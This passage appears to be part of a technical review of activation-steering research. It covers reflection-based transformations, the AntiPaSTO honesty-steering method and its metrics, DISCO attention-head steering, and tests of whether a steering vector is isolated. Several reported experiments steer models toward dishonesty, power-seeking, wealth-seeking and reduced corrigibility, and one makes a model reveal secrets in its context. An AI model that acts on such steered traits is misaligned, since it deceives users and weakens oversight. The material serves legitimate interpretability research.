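| Householder reflections (HRA) | $(I - 2u_1u_1^\top)\cdots(I - 2u_ru_r^\top)\,h$ | Yes |
| ETHER | $(I - 2uu^\top)\,h$ | Yes |
| ETHER+ | $(I - uu^\top + vv^\top)\,h$ | No |
| Suppressed activations | Keeps a part of $h$ linked to tokens whose scores later layers lower | No |

A Householder reflection subtracts twice the component of a hidden state $h$ along a unit vector $u$ from $h$. This reverses that component and leaves the part of $h$ perpendicular to $u$ unchanged. For example, with $u = (1, 0)$, the state $(12, 5)$ becomes $(-12, 5)$.

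Yuan, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Bridging The Gap between Low-rank and Orthogonal Adaptation via Householder Reflection Adaptation*, chain several learned reflections, whose product is still orthogonal. One vector defines each reflection, so for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, eight reflections need 32,768 numbers, while an arbitrary orthogonal matrix has about 8.4 million degrees of freedom. The chain leaves any direction orthogonal to all eight vectors unchanged.

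*ETHER* (Bini, Roth and colleagues, 2024) uses a single reflection, or one for each block of coordinates. The paper also proposes a relaxed version, ETHER+, that need not preserve length. If $c$ is the cosine between $u$ and $v$, ETHER+ stretches one direction by a factor of $1 + \sqrt{1-c^2}$ and shrinks another by $1 - \sqrt{1-c^2}$. With $u = (1,0)$ and $v = (0,1)$, the state $(12, 5)$ becomes $(0, 10)$. This deletes the token number and doubles the refusal number. A true reflection cannot do both, because it preserves length. It is unclear from the project's notes which version "ETHER" refers to.

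The last row follows the procedure that wassname describes in *Eliciting Suppressed Knowledge*, a companion project.

HRA and ETHER were designed to change a model's weights. Replacing a weight matrix $W$ with $WH$ is equivalent to reflecting each state just before multiplying it by $W$, and the output changes because $W$ itself stays the same. Yuan and colleagues used this to raise the accuracy of Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.6% to as much as 56.3%. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) also rotates the weights, during preference training. Clark's project instead puts the map inside the loss, so success with weights is weak evidence that it will help there.

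### Why a rotation cannot remove anything

Let $R$ be any orthogonal map, such as a rotation, a reflection or a chain of reflections. For any two states $a$ and $b$,

$$(Ra)\cdot(Rb) = a^\top R^\top R\, b = a \cdot b$$

Setting $b = a$ shows that lengths stay the same. Distances do too, because $\|Ra - Rb\| = \|R(a-b)\| = \|a-b\|$. Cosines and projection lengths depend only on dot products and norms, so they also stay the same.

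If a loss depends on the states only through these quantities, applying the same $R$ to every state, including the reference states, leaves the loss unchanged for every setting of the model's weights. Its gradient with respect to those weights is therefore also unchanged, and training from the same starting point takes the same steps, apart from rounding error. This holds for MSE and for any version of PrefVec that uses only lengths, angles and projections.

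Learning $R$ during training doesn't solve this problem, because the loss is the same for every orthogonal $R$ and so provides no gradient for choosing one.

The same goes for steering vectors. If we rotate every state, compute a difference in means and rotate the result back, we get

$$R^\top\!\left(\overline{Rh^+} - \overline{Rh^-}\right) = \overline{h^+} - \overline{h^-}$$

which is the vector we would have had without rotating.

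A rotation can nevertheless make a vector look cleaner. Take the contaminated refusal vector $(3, 4)$ and the rotation

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The vector now lies along a single coordinate, but that coordinate mixes token and refusal. Adding 5 units of it to a hidden state still changes the token number by 3.

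### When a transformation can change the result

A rotation or reflection can change the loss if the loss treats coordinates separately, as Rank does. Suppose the chosen state is $(3, 1)$ and the rejected state is $(1, -1)$. In both, the first number exceeds the second by 2, so the softmax gives the same distribution and the loss is zero, although the states are 2.8 apart. Flipping the sign of the first coordinate gives $(-3, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, which are still 2.8 apart, but the loss becomes 1.3.

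So a rotation could improve Rank for reasons unrelated to tokens. In models with oversized coordinates, such as Qwen2.5, a softmax over the state puts nearly all its weight on one of them. A rotation that spread those values out would make the loss depend on more of the state, even if token identity stayed where it was.

The notes' formula for PrefVec divides $h_c - h_r$ by $d$. If the code divides entry by entry, this version of PrefVec also depends on the choice of coordinates.

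Dropping or rescaling directions can change any of the losses. An SVD with dropped directions, ETHER+ and the suppressed-activation filter could all in principle reduce token content if they remove the right directions, but they could just as easily remove the behaviour.

Learning such a map together with the model also risks lowering the loss without changing the model. In the Rank example, a learned reflection could turn the second pair of states back into the first, which would reduce the loss from 1.3 to zero. For a single pair under MSE, ETHER+ could point $u$ along the difference between the states and remove that difference. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned, so we would have to freeze the map or check that the untransformed states have moved too.

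Exact orthogonality does not seem to explain why these maps are useful on weights either. Bini and colleagues compared an orthogonal method with and without the orthogonality constraint and found no significant difference in control or training stability.

### The results

The project's notes changed over time, and two versions report different experiments. The earlier version by wassname lists the best score that each method reached on a shifted test during a search over settings:

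| Method | Best score | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with restricted gradient | 1.279 | 207 |
| DPO | 1.276 | 248 |
| HRA with Rank ("side") | 1.229 | 182 |
| ETHER with PrefVec | 1.183 | 321 |
| Orthogonal map with PrefVec | 1.152 | 259 |
| HRA with Rank (hidden states) | 1.152 | 259 |
| SVD with MSE (hidden states) | 1.017 | 14 |

The scores appear to be ratios to the original model's accuracy, in which case DPO's best run improved on it by about 28%. No transformed method matched DPO.

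The later version by wassname reports a different experiment, with accuracy as the score. The project trained each model on 750 pairs from a dataset called "unhelpful_alpaca" and tested it on more pairs of the same kind, on a shifted set about illegal requests, and on an unrelated set about justice:

| Method | Same kind | Shifted | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.064 | 0.386 | 0.361 |
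| DPO | 0.900 | 0.215 | 0.339 |
| DPO with restricted gradient | 0.894 | 0.207 | 0.339 |
| ETHER, PrefVec with angle loss | 0.994 | 0.157 | 0.381 |
| ETHER, PrefVec with orth loss | 0.998 | 0.726 | 0.382 |
| HRA, PrefVec | 0.994 | 0.762 | 0.386 |
| Suppressed activations, PrefVec with abs_proj loss | 0.996 | 0.776 | 0.378 |
| ETHER, PrefVec with sep loss | 0.996 | 0.787 | 0.358 |
| ETHER, PrefVec with abs_proj loss | 0.994 | 0.888 | 0.369 |

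Before training, the model disagreed with the labels on about 94% of the kind of pairs used in training, so training had to reverse its preferences, and every method did. On the shifted set, DPO made the model worse, while most of the hidden-state methods made it much better.

A score of 0.157 is also well below the score of about 0.5 expected from guessing between two answers. That model preferred the wrong answer 84% of the time. The loss apparently determined whether the new preference carried over to the shifted set or reversed there.

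### Why the transformation gets no credit

The four ETHER rows use the same transformation with different losses, and their scores span a range of 0.73. Only one pair of rows shares a named loss but differs in the transformation. With that loss, abs_proj, ETHER scored 0.888 and suppressed activations scored 0.776, a gap of 0.11. The table has no row for PrefVec without a transformation, so we cannot tell whether either transformation helped.

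If the project used ETHER's strict reflection, and if the losses depend only on angles and projections, as several of their names suggest, then the invariance proof implies that the reflection had no effect. The whole range from 0.157 to 0.888 would come from the losses, their settings and chance.

A third set of results, for the small model TinyLlama, comes closer to having a control. After training on mathematics preferences, the scores on a shifted test were 1.006 for DPO, 1.063 for a method called "side", 1.085 for the orthogonal map and 1.091 for HRA. In the search results, the prefixes "side" and "hs" (for hidden states) seem to indicate which activations a method uses. If "side" alone means no transformation, the untransformed method achieved about two thirds of HRA's advantage over DPO. But the notes don't define the term, and the orthogonal and HRA runs may have used different activations.

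Chance could also account for much of the result. Averaging over five random seeds and tuning each method are still to be done. The search results report the best run of each method, which favours methods with more runs. If scores followed a bell curve, the best of 248 runs would typically be about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 14 about 1.7. The search also ranked runs by their score on the shifted test, so each method's best score is likely too high.

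DPO may also have been a weak baseline in the later experiment. It reached 0.931 on its training pairs, while the hidden-state methods reached at least 0.993, so part of the difference could come from how well each method learned the training data. In an online comment, wassname wrote that DPO has "never worked for me or anyone I know".

Accuracy on pairs does not show whether a model can still write coherently, because it requires only that the model give one finished answer a higher probability than another. Coherent output was still a planned goal for the project. In the later AntiPaSTO paper, Clark reports that MSE, rank and DPO-style losses on hidden states made the outputs collapse. In the same paper, a fixed SVD projection followed by PCA did 89% worse than the full method, which Clark attributes to a poor match between the fixed directions and the task.

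### An experiment that would settle it

To credit the transformation, we would have to vary it and hold everything else fixed. Each of these versions should run with both MSE, which ignores rotations, and Rank, which does not:

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No transformation | The missing control |
| Fixed random rotation | Must match the control under MSE, or the code has an error |
| Learned reflections | Shows whether better coordinates help Rank |
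| Leading token directions removed | Tests the claim about token identity |
| Same number of random directions removed | Shows whether removing any directions would do |
| Suppressed activations | Tests this choice of directions against the others |

The token directions could be the leading singular directions of the centred unembedding, or J-lens vectors in the middle layers. Every version should use the same seeds, data order and number of tuning runs. Tuning should use one shifted dataset and the final scores should come from others, on at least two models. DPO should train until its accuracy on the training pairs matches that of the other methods. Each trained model should also generate some text, so that any collapse is visible.

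Five seeds would probably be too few. If accuracy on the shifted test varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of about 0.06 when the runs are independent. A gap of 0.11, like the one between ETHER and suppressed activations, would be less than two standard errors. Using twenty seeds would halve the standard error, and pairing runs by seed could reduce it further.

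Clark's explanation would gain support if removing token directions worked better than both the control and removing random directions, under both losses and on most of the shifted tests. If learned reflections helped under Rank but removing token directions did not, the benefit would come from how Rank treats coordinates. If the control did as well as everything else, the loss alone would explain the good results and the transformation would be unnecessary.

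## Choosing a subspace from the model's weights and activity

Clark's earlier transformation experiments compared hidden states on finished answers, so the differences partly reflected the answers' wording. AntiPaSTO, Clark's 2026 method, compares prompts that stop before the answer begins. It measures the effect of steering mainly along eight directions chosen from the model's weights and hidden states. Using only eight directions could leave out most token identity, but only if they are chosen well.

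### Stopping before the answer

Each training pair is two prompts that differ in one word. For example, one begins "You are honest" and the other "You are dishonest", and both continue with the same text, such as "What is the capital of France?". Clark built 800 pairs from templates, so the main human input was the choice of the two words. The model processes both prompts without generating any text, and the method subtracts one prompt's hidden state at the last token from the other's.

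Both prompts end in the same token, so the current token cancels in the difference. If the model continued, it might answer "Paris" to one prompt and "Berlin" to the other. Clark reasons that the difference must already contain some of the information that determines which answer the model gives, but acknowledges that some may remain at earlier positions, where attention can retrieve it later.

The predicted token does not cancel, so in a late layer the difference for this question could be mostly "Paris" minus "Berlin". This risk applies to AntiPaSTO, which computes its loss at about 90% of the depth (layer 23 of 26 in Gemma-3-1B), where hidden states already encode the next token. Varying the text helps because the two opening words then change from pair to pair and should largely average out.

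Clark describes the two states as about 95% identical, which could mean that their cosine is 0.95 or that the difference between them is 5% as long as either state. If the states have equal length, a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to a difference of 32%, and a difference of 5% corresponds to a cosine of 0.999.

### Three sets of directions

The eight directions are supposed to lie where three sets overlap:

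- Task directions separate the two prompts. PCA on the differences between paired states finds them.
- Suppressed directions contain what the middle layers write to the residual stream but the later layers and the unembedding do not use.
- Write directions are those that the edited layers can add to the stream. They are the column span of the matrices that produce the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks.

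The overlap should exclude directions that are unrelated to honesty, that mainly set the next token, or that the edit cannot reach. However, each set has a limitation.

Every pair in the task set contrasts honesty with dishonesty in the same order, so PCA would remove that contrast if it first subtracted the average difference, as in the repeng example.

The write set may exclude almost no directions. An MLP's output matrix usually has several times as many columns as rows, so its columns normally span the whole space of hidden states. The set narrows the choice of subspace only if the method keeps just the strongest directions.

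Finding the overlap is also difficult. Hidden states in Gemma-3-1B have 1,152 dimensions, and two unrelated eight-dimensional subspaces of that space almost certainly share only the zero vector. An eight-dimensional overlap is guaranteed only if the dimensions of the two subspaces add up to at least 1,160. With smaller subspaces, the method needs to approximate the overlap, and the result depends on how it does so.

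### Suppressed activations

The suppressed set is the one that should keep out the next token. In online comments, wassname suggests that models use activations that are unlikely to become output, because they are small or suppressed, as a scratch pad. Clark's formula for the suppressed activations, read as two subtractions, is

$$s = \sum_\ell \text{ReLU}(\Delta h_\ell) - \sum_\ell \text{ReLU}(-\Delta h_\ell) - \text{proj}_{\text{out}}$$

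Here $\Delta h_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$ is the change from one layer to the next, ReLU replaces negative entries with zero, and $\text{proj}_{\text{out}}$ is the part the unembedding reads.

On this reading, the formula does not match the description. For any number $x$, $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x) = x$, so if both sums cover the same layers, the first two terms add up to the total change. Suppose one coordinate goes from 0 to 3 and back to 0, while another goes from 0 to 3 and stays there. The first has been suppressed but gets $3 - 3 = 0$, and the second gets 3. Taking the smaller of the two sums for each coordinate would give 3 and 0, which fits the description better.

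The last term needs a limit too, because subtracting every direction that the unembedding reads would normally leave nothing.

Even a correct measure of suppression might not exclude token identity. In the same comments, wassname cites evidence that neurons which lower the probability of certain classes of tokens become much more common in the final layers. If earlier layers promote "Berlin" and later layers suppress it, the suppressed activations may include the direction for "Berlin", and so contain information about a token the model did not write.

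### Rotating inside the weights

The eight directions determine only how the loss judges an edit. The edit itself changes the weight matrices that write to the residual stream, in layers from 10% to 90% of the depth. An SVD factors each matrix as $W = USV^\top$. Multiplying an input $x$ by $V^\top$ gives its singular-vector coordinates, $S$ rescales each coordinate, and $U$ turns the result into an output. AntiPaSTO replaces the matrix with

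$$W'(\alpha) = U\,(S + \alpha\,\Delta S)\,R(\alpha)\,V^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering coefficient, $\Delta S$ is a learned change in scale and $R(\alpha)$ is a learned rotation. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the original matrix, and reversing the sign of $\alpha$ reverses the rotation. Unlike rotating every hidden state before a comparison, this changes the model's output, because $U$ stays where it was.

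The adapter changes only some of the coordinates, up to 128 per matrix. It scores coordinate $k$ by

$$\text{score}_k = s_k \cdot \text{std}(x \cdot v_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the singular value and $v_k$ the input direction. A direction with a singular value of 10 that varies by 0.1 scores 1, while one with a singular value of 2 that varies by 3 scores 6. A third of the chosen directions score highly on the honest prompts, a third on the dishonest ones, and a third on the difference between them.

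Rotating in the opposite direction does not produce exactly the opposite effect. If the input is $(1, 0)$ and $S$ leaves both coordinates unchanged, rotating by 60° in either direction gives $(0.5, 0.87)$ or $(0.5, -0.87)$. The shifts are $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, which are 120° apart instead of 180°. Clark sets the default maximum at 60° and explains that the effects are opposite only for small angles. Near the maximum, the adapter would also make a change that is the same for honest and dishonest steering.

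### The loss and the coherence limit

Let $d$ be the difference between the paired states in the original model. Steering with $\alpha = +1$ changes this difference by $\delta_+$, and steering with $\alpha = -1$ changes it by $\delta_-$. The central quantity in the loss is

$$a = \cos(\delta_+, d)\,\cos(\delta_-, d)\;\frac{\|P\delta_+\|\,\|P\delta_-\|}{\|\delta_+\|\,\|\delta_-\|}$$

where $P$ projects onto the eight directions. In Clark's pseudocode, the cosines also use the projected vectors. Training makes $a$ as negative as possible, which requires one shift to go along $d$ and the other against it.

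For example, suppose the subspace is the first coordinate axis, with $d = (1, 0)$, $\delta_+ = (3, 4)$ and $\delta_- = (-3, 4)$. After projection, the cosines are 1 and $-1$, and the fraction is $9/25$, so $a = -0.36$. Setting the second coordinates of $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ to 0 would lower $a$ to its minimum of $-1$. The loss therefore penalizes changes outside the subspace but still allows them.

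A second part of the loss limits how far steering may move the next-token probabilities. For each token, it computes the total variation, which is the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others. Beyond the following limit, a penalty starts to grow:

$$\theta = 0.3\sqrt{H + 0.1}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the original prediction in nats. If the model puts all its probability on one token ($H = 0$), at most 9.5% of the probability can move without a penalty. At $H = 4$, the limit is 61%. This limit should prevent steering from crudely promoting one token, at least on the training prompts.

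The same limit would stop steering from reversing a confident choice between two tokens. If "Yes" has more than about three quarters of the probability and "No" has the rest, lowering "Yes" below a half exceeds the limit. Clark also guarantees that the probability of steered and unsteered text diverging over a whole passage is at most the sum of the per-token limits. Each limit is at least 0.095, so by the 11th token the sum exceeds 1 and no longer restricts that probability.

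A third part of the loss penalises the adapter if the two signs of $\alpha$ do not move the model's preferences in opposite directions. Clark turns this penalty off for the first half of training, because leaving it on from the start reduced the main score from about 15 to less than 1. The loss does not specify which sign means honest, so that has to be determined after training with a small labelled set.

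### What Steering F1 counts

Clark tested the adapters on 1,360 moral dilemmas from the DailyDilemmas benchmark. In one, a project manager notices a colleague using company resources for a personal project, and the model answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether to report it. The benchmark's labels record which values favour each action. Clark added control questions whose answers honesty steering should not change, about mathematics and arbitrary preferences such as a favourite colour.

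Let $C$ be the number of target answers that flip in the intended direction, $W$ the number that flip the wrong way, $A$ the number of control answers that flip, and $T$ the number of target questions. The score uses

$$N = \max(0, C - W), \qquad P = \frac{N}{N + A}, \qquad R = \frac{N}{T}$$

$$\text{Steering F1} = 100\,r\,\frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Flips count more when the original answer was confident. The factor $r$ is supposed to penalise weak shifts in probability, but the quantity it is based on is 0.99 for a baseline that changed no answers.

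In the main run on Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO scored 31.2, compared with 4.5 for prompts that tell the model to be honest or dishonest. It flipped 29.9% of target answers in the intended direction and 1.9% in the wrong direction. It also flipped 47.0% of the control answers, close to the 50% expected if the answers under the two settings were unrelated coin tosses.

This is hard to see from the score because control flips lower only the precision $P$. If the two sets of questions were the same size, and we ignore the weights and $r$, these percentages would give an F1 of about 32. With no control flips, it would be about 44, so changing nearly half the answers that should stay the same lowers F1 by only about 12 points. Using fewer control questions would raise the score, because $A$ is a count.

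Some control answers may flip easily because the model barely prefers blue to red. But in an example run on OLMo-3-7B-Think, the scores for unrelated answers moved further than those for the target honesty answers. Moving $\alpha$ from $-1$ to $+1$ shifted the average honesty score by 0.8 nats, the mathematics score by 1.0 and the preference score by 1.6.

One possible cause is that the adapter pushes the model towards "Yes" in general. All the questions use the same two answers, so this would flip many controls. It would also produce few wrong flips if honesty usually favoured "Yes" in the dilemmas. Counting flips separately for dilemmas where honesty favours "Yes" and where it favours "No" would show whether the adapter changes honesty or just the score of the "Yes" token.

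In Clark's worked example from the same model, the "tell a white lie" score was 1.125 with steering towards honesty, 0.625 with no steering and 1.000 with steering towards dishonesty. Clark calls the change monotonic, but steering in either direction raised the score, and the model answered "Yes" in all three cases.

### Does the subspace make the difference?

Clark replaced one component at a time on Gemma-3-1B, using three random seeds except where noted:

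| Version | Steering F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.4 ± 5.5 |
| No weighting of directions by consistency | 14.2 ± 6.4 |
| No learned change in scale | 10.7 ± 7.3 |
| Random subspace in the loss | 8.3 ± 7.6 |
| No coherence limit | 5.2 ± 3.8 |
| Random singular directions in the adapter | 1.8 ± 1.7 |
| LoRA instead of the singular-vector adapter | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
| No rotation (two seeds) | 0.2 |

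Using a random subspace lowers the average score by 13.1 points. If the ± values are standard deviations over seeds, the difference has a standard error of about 5.4, so it is 2.4 standard errors from zero. With three seeds per version, that is suggestive but not conclusive. The full method scored 21.4 here but 31.2 in the headline run on the same model, so results can differ by about ten points for reasons other than the component being tested.

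A random subspace is also a weak baseline. Eight random directions in a 1,152-dimensional space contain about 0.7% of a typical vector's squared length, so the fraction in the formula for $a$ starts at about 0.007. The adapter then has little effect on the loss, and training would suffer even if token identity played no role. The comparison does not show whether the suppressed set contributes anything. Testing that would require a run with only the task directions, and another that replaces the suppressed set with a plain projection away from the leading token directions.

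The failure of Clark's fixed SVD projection is no more informative about the subspace, because that version also dropped the learning.

Choosing the adapter's singular directions by weight and activity made a much bigger difference than choosing the loss subspace. Random singular directions often have small singular values or vary little on the prompts, so rotating them barely changes the output. The result is good evidence that the adapter needs influential directions, but it does not show that the chosen ones are specific to honesty.

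Differences between seeds are another reason to doubt that the method isolates an honesty direction. Steering was often easier towards honesty than dishonesty, or the reverse, but only 8% of questions showed the same asymmetry consistently across 500 runs. Clark finds this encouraging, because better initialisation might fix the asymmetry. The inconsistency also suggests that different runs find different ways to change the answers, which we would not expect if they had all isolated the same direction.

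### Larger models and the plain baseline

Prompting is a demanding comparison, since Wu and colleagues found that it beat every steering method on AxBench. These are Clark's results with simple honest and dishonest prompts; the flip rates are for AntiPaSTO:

| Model | AntiPaSTO F1 | Prompting F1 | Target flips | Control flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 38.7 | 0.0 | 42.9% | 19.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 31.2 | 4.5 | 29.9% | 47.0% |
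| Gemma-3-4B | 5.5 | 0.6 | 6.3% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.9 | 17.2 | 51.2% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2 | 0.0 | 14.0% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 2.6 | 13.2% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.7 | 0.0 | 36.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 19.9 | 12.9% | 50.6% |

AntiPaSTO beat simple prompting on seven of the eight models. It also flipped a larger share of control answers than of target answers on seven of the eight. Only the smallest model showed clearly selective steering.

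The results for the three models above 4 billion parameters are the best from an exploratory search in which most random initialisations failed. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than prompting even after this search. The typical result on a large model is probably well below the numbers in the table.

The plain steering baseline, which adds a vector from PCA or a difference in means, scored close to zero on most models. Clark concludes that optimisation finds directions that simple arithmetic misses. However, the baseline flipped no target or control answers on Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B. Even a poor direction would flip some answers if the vector were long enough, so the coefficient was probably too small. The paper's evaluation uses coefficients of $-1$, 0 and $+1$, which suit an adapter trained at those values but are arbitrary for a raw vector.

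Clark used repeng, so the baseline may also have relied on that library's faulty PCA. If it did, its vectors may have contained little about honesty. A fairer comparison would use a plain difference in means, with its layer and coefficient tuned on the same validation data and under the same coherence limit as AntiPaSTO. Even without these changes, the baseline scored 6.1 on Qwen3-4B, about two thirds of AntiPaSTO's score, but Clark writes that it scored 0.9 or below for all model sizes.

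Training an adapter for a 4-billion-parameter model takes about an hour on one A100 GPU, while computing a plain vector takes seconds, leaving plenty of time to tune it.

### Steering inside attention heads

Tuned difference-in-means vectors work on some behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models on which Clark's plain baseline failed. In *DISCO*, Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025) found that adding these vectors to the queries and values inside attention heads often worked better than adding them to the residual stream.

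An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the normalised hidden state at each position. The dot product of the current query with an earlier key determines how much attention that position gets. The head outputs the average of the values, weighted by attention. DISCO computes a difference in means for the queries and another for the values, then adds each, scaled by its own coefficient.

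Adding a vector $v$ to every value adds exactly $v$ to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to 1. Adding $a q$ to every query instead changes the relative attention to positions $i$ and $j$:

$$\frac{A'_i}{A'_j} = \frac{A_i}{A_j}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{a\, q \cdot (k_i - k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $k_i$ and $k_j$ are the keys and $d is the number of entries in each. If two positions each have 50% of the attention, an exponent of 1.1 changes their shares to 75% and 25%. Adding the same vector to every key does not change the attention, because it changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount.

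Torop and colleagues chose the query and value spaces because the positive and negative examples separate well there. To measure this, they assigned each test example to the nearer of the two group averages, separately for every head. They tested truthfulness, power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In all eight combinations of trait and model, high accuracy was more common among query and value spaces than among head outputs.

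Part of the reason may be that queries and values are linear maps of the state at the current position, which already contains everything earlier layers have gathered there. But a head's output is an average over many positions, some of which may contain little about the behaviour. Information about the final answer's wording could also help the classifier in the query and value spaces.

How well a space separates the examples is a poor guide to how well it works for steering. Key spaces also separated the examples well, but adding a constant vector to the keys has no effect.

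For steering, they tuned the coefficients on validation data and, for the three behaviours in the table, allowed at most 3% of validation responses to be incoherent. GPT-4o rated how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 1 to 4:

| Where the vector goes | Llama, power | Llama, corrigibility | Llama, wealth | Gemma, power | Gemma, corrigibility | Gemma, wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
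| No steering | 1.83 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Layer output | 2.49 | 2.78 | 2.11 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 2.09 |
| Head outputs | 2.62 | 2.59 | 2.14 | 2.27 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Attention input | 2.91 | 2.99 | 2.25 | 2.61 | 3.03 | 1.94 |
| Queries | 2.54 | 3.29 | 2.05 | 1.73 | 2.66 | 1.66 |
| Values | 2.98 | 2.93 | 2.43 | 2.57 | 3.17 | 2.25 |
| Queries and values | 3.11 | 3.49 | 2.47 | 2.70 | 3.61 | 2.13 |

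The best method was one of the three DISCO versions in 13 of 16 comparisons, which included tests of suppressing these behaviours and of truthfulness. Having three versions gives DISCO more chances to win, but the version that steers both queries and values was by itself best or tied for best in nine comparisons.

The gain over steering the attention input comes from the separate coefficients and the choice of heads. Torop and colleagues prove that adding a difference in means to the attention input is the same as steering the queries and values of every head in that layer with one shared coefficient. The query coefficient could be three to eight times as large as the value coefficient before the text became incoherent, so a shared coefficient steers the queries too little. "Disentangled" in the method's full name, DISentangled COmmunication Steering, refers to steering queries and values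 separately, not to separating behaviour from token identity.

The truthfulness results fit the idea that query steering redirects attention. On multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is in the prompt, steering Llama's queries raised accuracy from 72.0% to 84.4%, while steering its values raised it to 79.0%. When the model had to write an answer itself, steering the values worked better, with 83.1% of answers both true and informative, compared with 65.8% for queries and 46.1% without steering.

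In a later project, wassname steered queries with a vector for secrets and reports that the model revealed the secrets in 50–100% of cases, depending on the setting. There too, the information was presumably already in the context for attention to retrieve.

A value-steering vector can still encode token identity, like any other steering vector. The head's output matrix turns it into a fixed vector in the residual stream, so we can project token directions out of that vector or read it with the Jacobian lens. Query steering adds no fixed vector to the stream, but it can still promote a token by making the head copy more from positions where that token occurs. Torop and colleagues checked whether steered text stayed coherent, but they used nothing like Clark's control questions in their comparisons, so DISCO's higher scores could come with just as many unwanted changes.

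## Testing whether a direction has been isolated

Suppose one of these methods has turned a raw steering vector $v$ into a cleaned vector $v'$. To show that $v'$ is better isolated, we need evidence that it still produces the target behaviour and has fewer other effects than $v$. A high score on the target behaviour supports only the first claim. The tests below need only the two vectors and a model to steer, so they work with any method.

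### Comparing the raw and cleaned vectors

Researchers should make every choice before the final test. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) split the examples for each behaviour into three sets: one for computing a difference in means, one for choosing the layer and coefficient, and one for testing. Raj chose the coefficient with the largest effect on the behaviour among those that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a limit, then froze the settings before testing.

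Across four models and seven behaviours, the frozen vectors moved the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on new questions, compared with 0.125 on the questions used for selection. The limits on benchmark losses were met less reliably on new data. Only 9 of 24 settings passed Raj's tests on both the behaviour and the benchmarks with a limit of one percentage point, compared with 40 of 55 with a limit of three points.

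We should compare the original vector $v$ with the cleaned vector $v'$ twice, first at equal length and then with each at its own best coefficient. The first comparison controls for the cleaning having shortened the vector. The second is needed because $v'$ can require a larger coefficient but still do less damage at that coefficient. If the two vectors have the same side effects whenever they produce the same amount of the target behaviour, the cleaning only changed the steering strength, which is evidence against isolation.

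Vectors of equal length can still disturb the model to different degrees. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match vectors by how much they change next-token predictions on unrelated prompts, measured as a KL divergence. For a small edit $cv$, this is about

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$ records how strongly the predictions respond to movement in each direction. If $v^\top F v$ is 4 for one vector and 1 for another, the second needs twice the coefficient. Once we have matched the disturbance in this way, the better-isolated vector should have the larger effect on the target behaviour.

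The next test is to steer with the removed part, $v - v'$, alone. It makes sense to try it both at its own length and rescaled to the length of $v$, as in the tool-choice experiments. If the removed part produces the behaviour and $v'$ does not, the raw vector's effect came from the part we wanted to discard.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with the answers lettered A, B and C. They used gradients to find the few directions that most affected the score differences between the letters. The part of the vector in those directions had only 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of its effect on the letters, while the rest kept 1.0%. Removing the part in those directions did not make the vector's effect follow the meaning of the answers any better.

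### Changing the tokens, wording and language

Gao and colleagues could tell whether the vector encoded an answer's letter or its meaning because they reassigned the letters after building it. Suppose C stood for "expected" in the questions used to build the vector, but A stands for it in the test questions. A vector for "expected" should now favour A, while a vector for the letter C should still favour C.

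Steering with this vector seemed to work on the original lettering, where it widened the log-probability gap between the target answer and its opposite by 4.63. Under five other letterings, it widened the gap between the letters those answers originally had by 3.00 to 4.13, but changed the gap between the answers themselves by only $-0.97$ to 2.18.

The results depended heavily on layer and position. At half the depth of the network, the vectors followed meaning slightly more than letters on average, but at three quarters of the depth they followed letters more in all four models. Taking the hidden states at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, cut the effect on letters by 98%. On another dataset, about whether actions are good or bad, steering followed meaning, but the researchers mostly used earlier layers there, which may explain the difference.

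For behaviours without lettered answers, we can test the vector on prompts that are reworded, translated or end in different tokens. A refusal vector that works in English but fails in French probably depends on how English refusals begin. Some loss is normal, though. When Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions in one subject area and tested them in another, the vectors kept a median of 46.5% of their original effect in the nine cases where that effect was clear. We should therefore compare the shares of their effect that $v$ and $v'$ keep. If cleaning was supposed to remove token identity but $v'$ keeps no larger a share than $v$ when the tokens change, that is evidence against isolation.

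The tests should also include free text. Raj had a language model rate how strongly open-ended answers showed each behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered against it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in two Llama 2 models, where a refusal vector clearly changed multiple-choice scores but did not increase refusals in free-text responses.

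### Random and shuffled vectors

Any large enough edit can change a model's answers, so we also need to steer with several vectors that should have no particular meaning. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths. The real vectors had much larger effects, but a different random vector might have given a different baseline.

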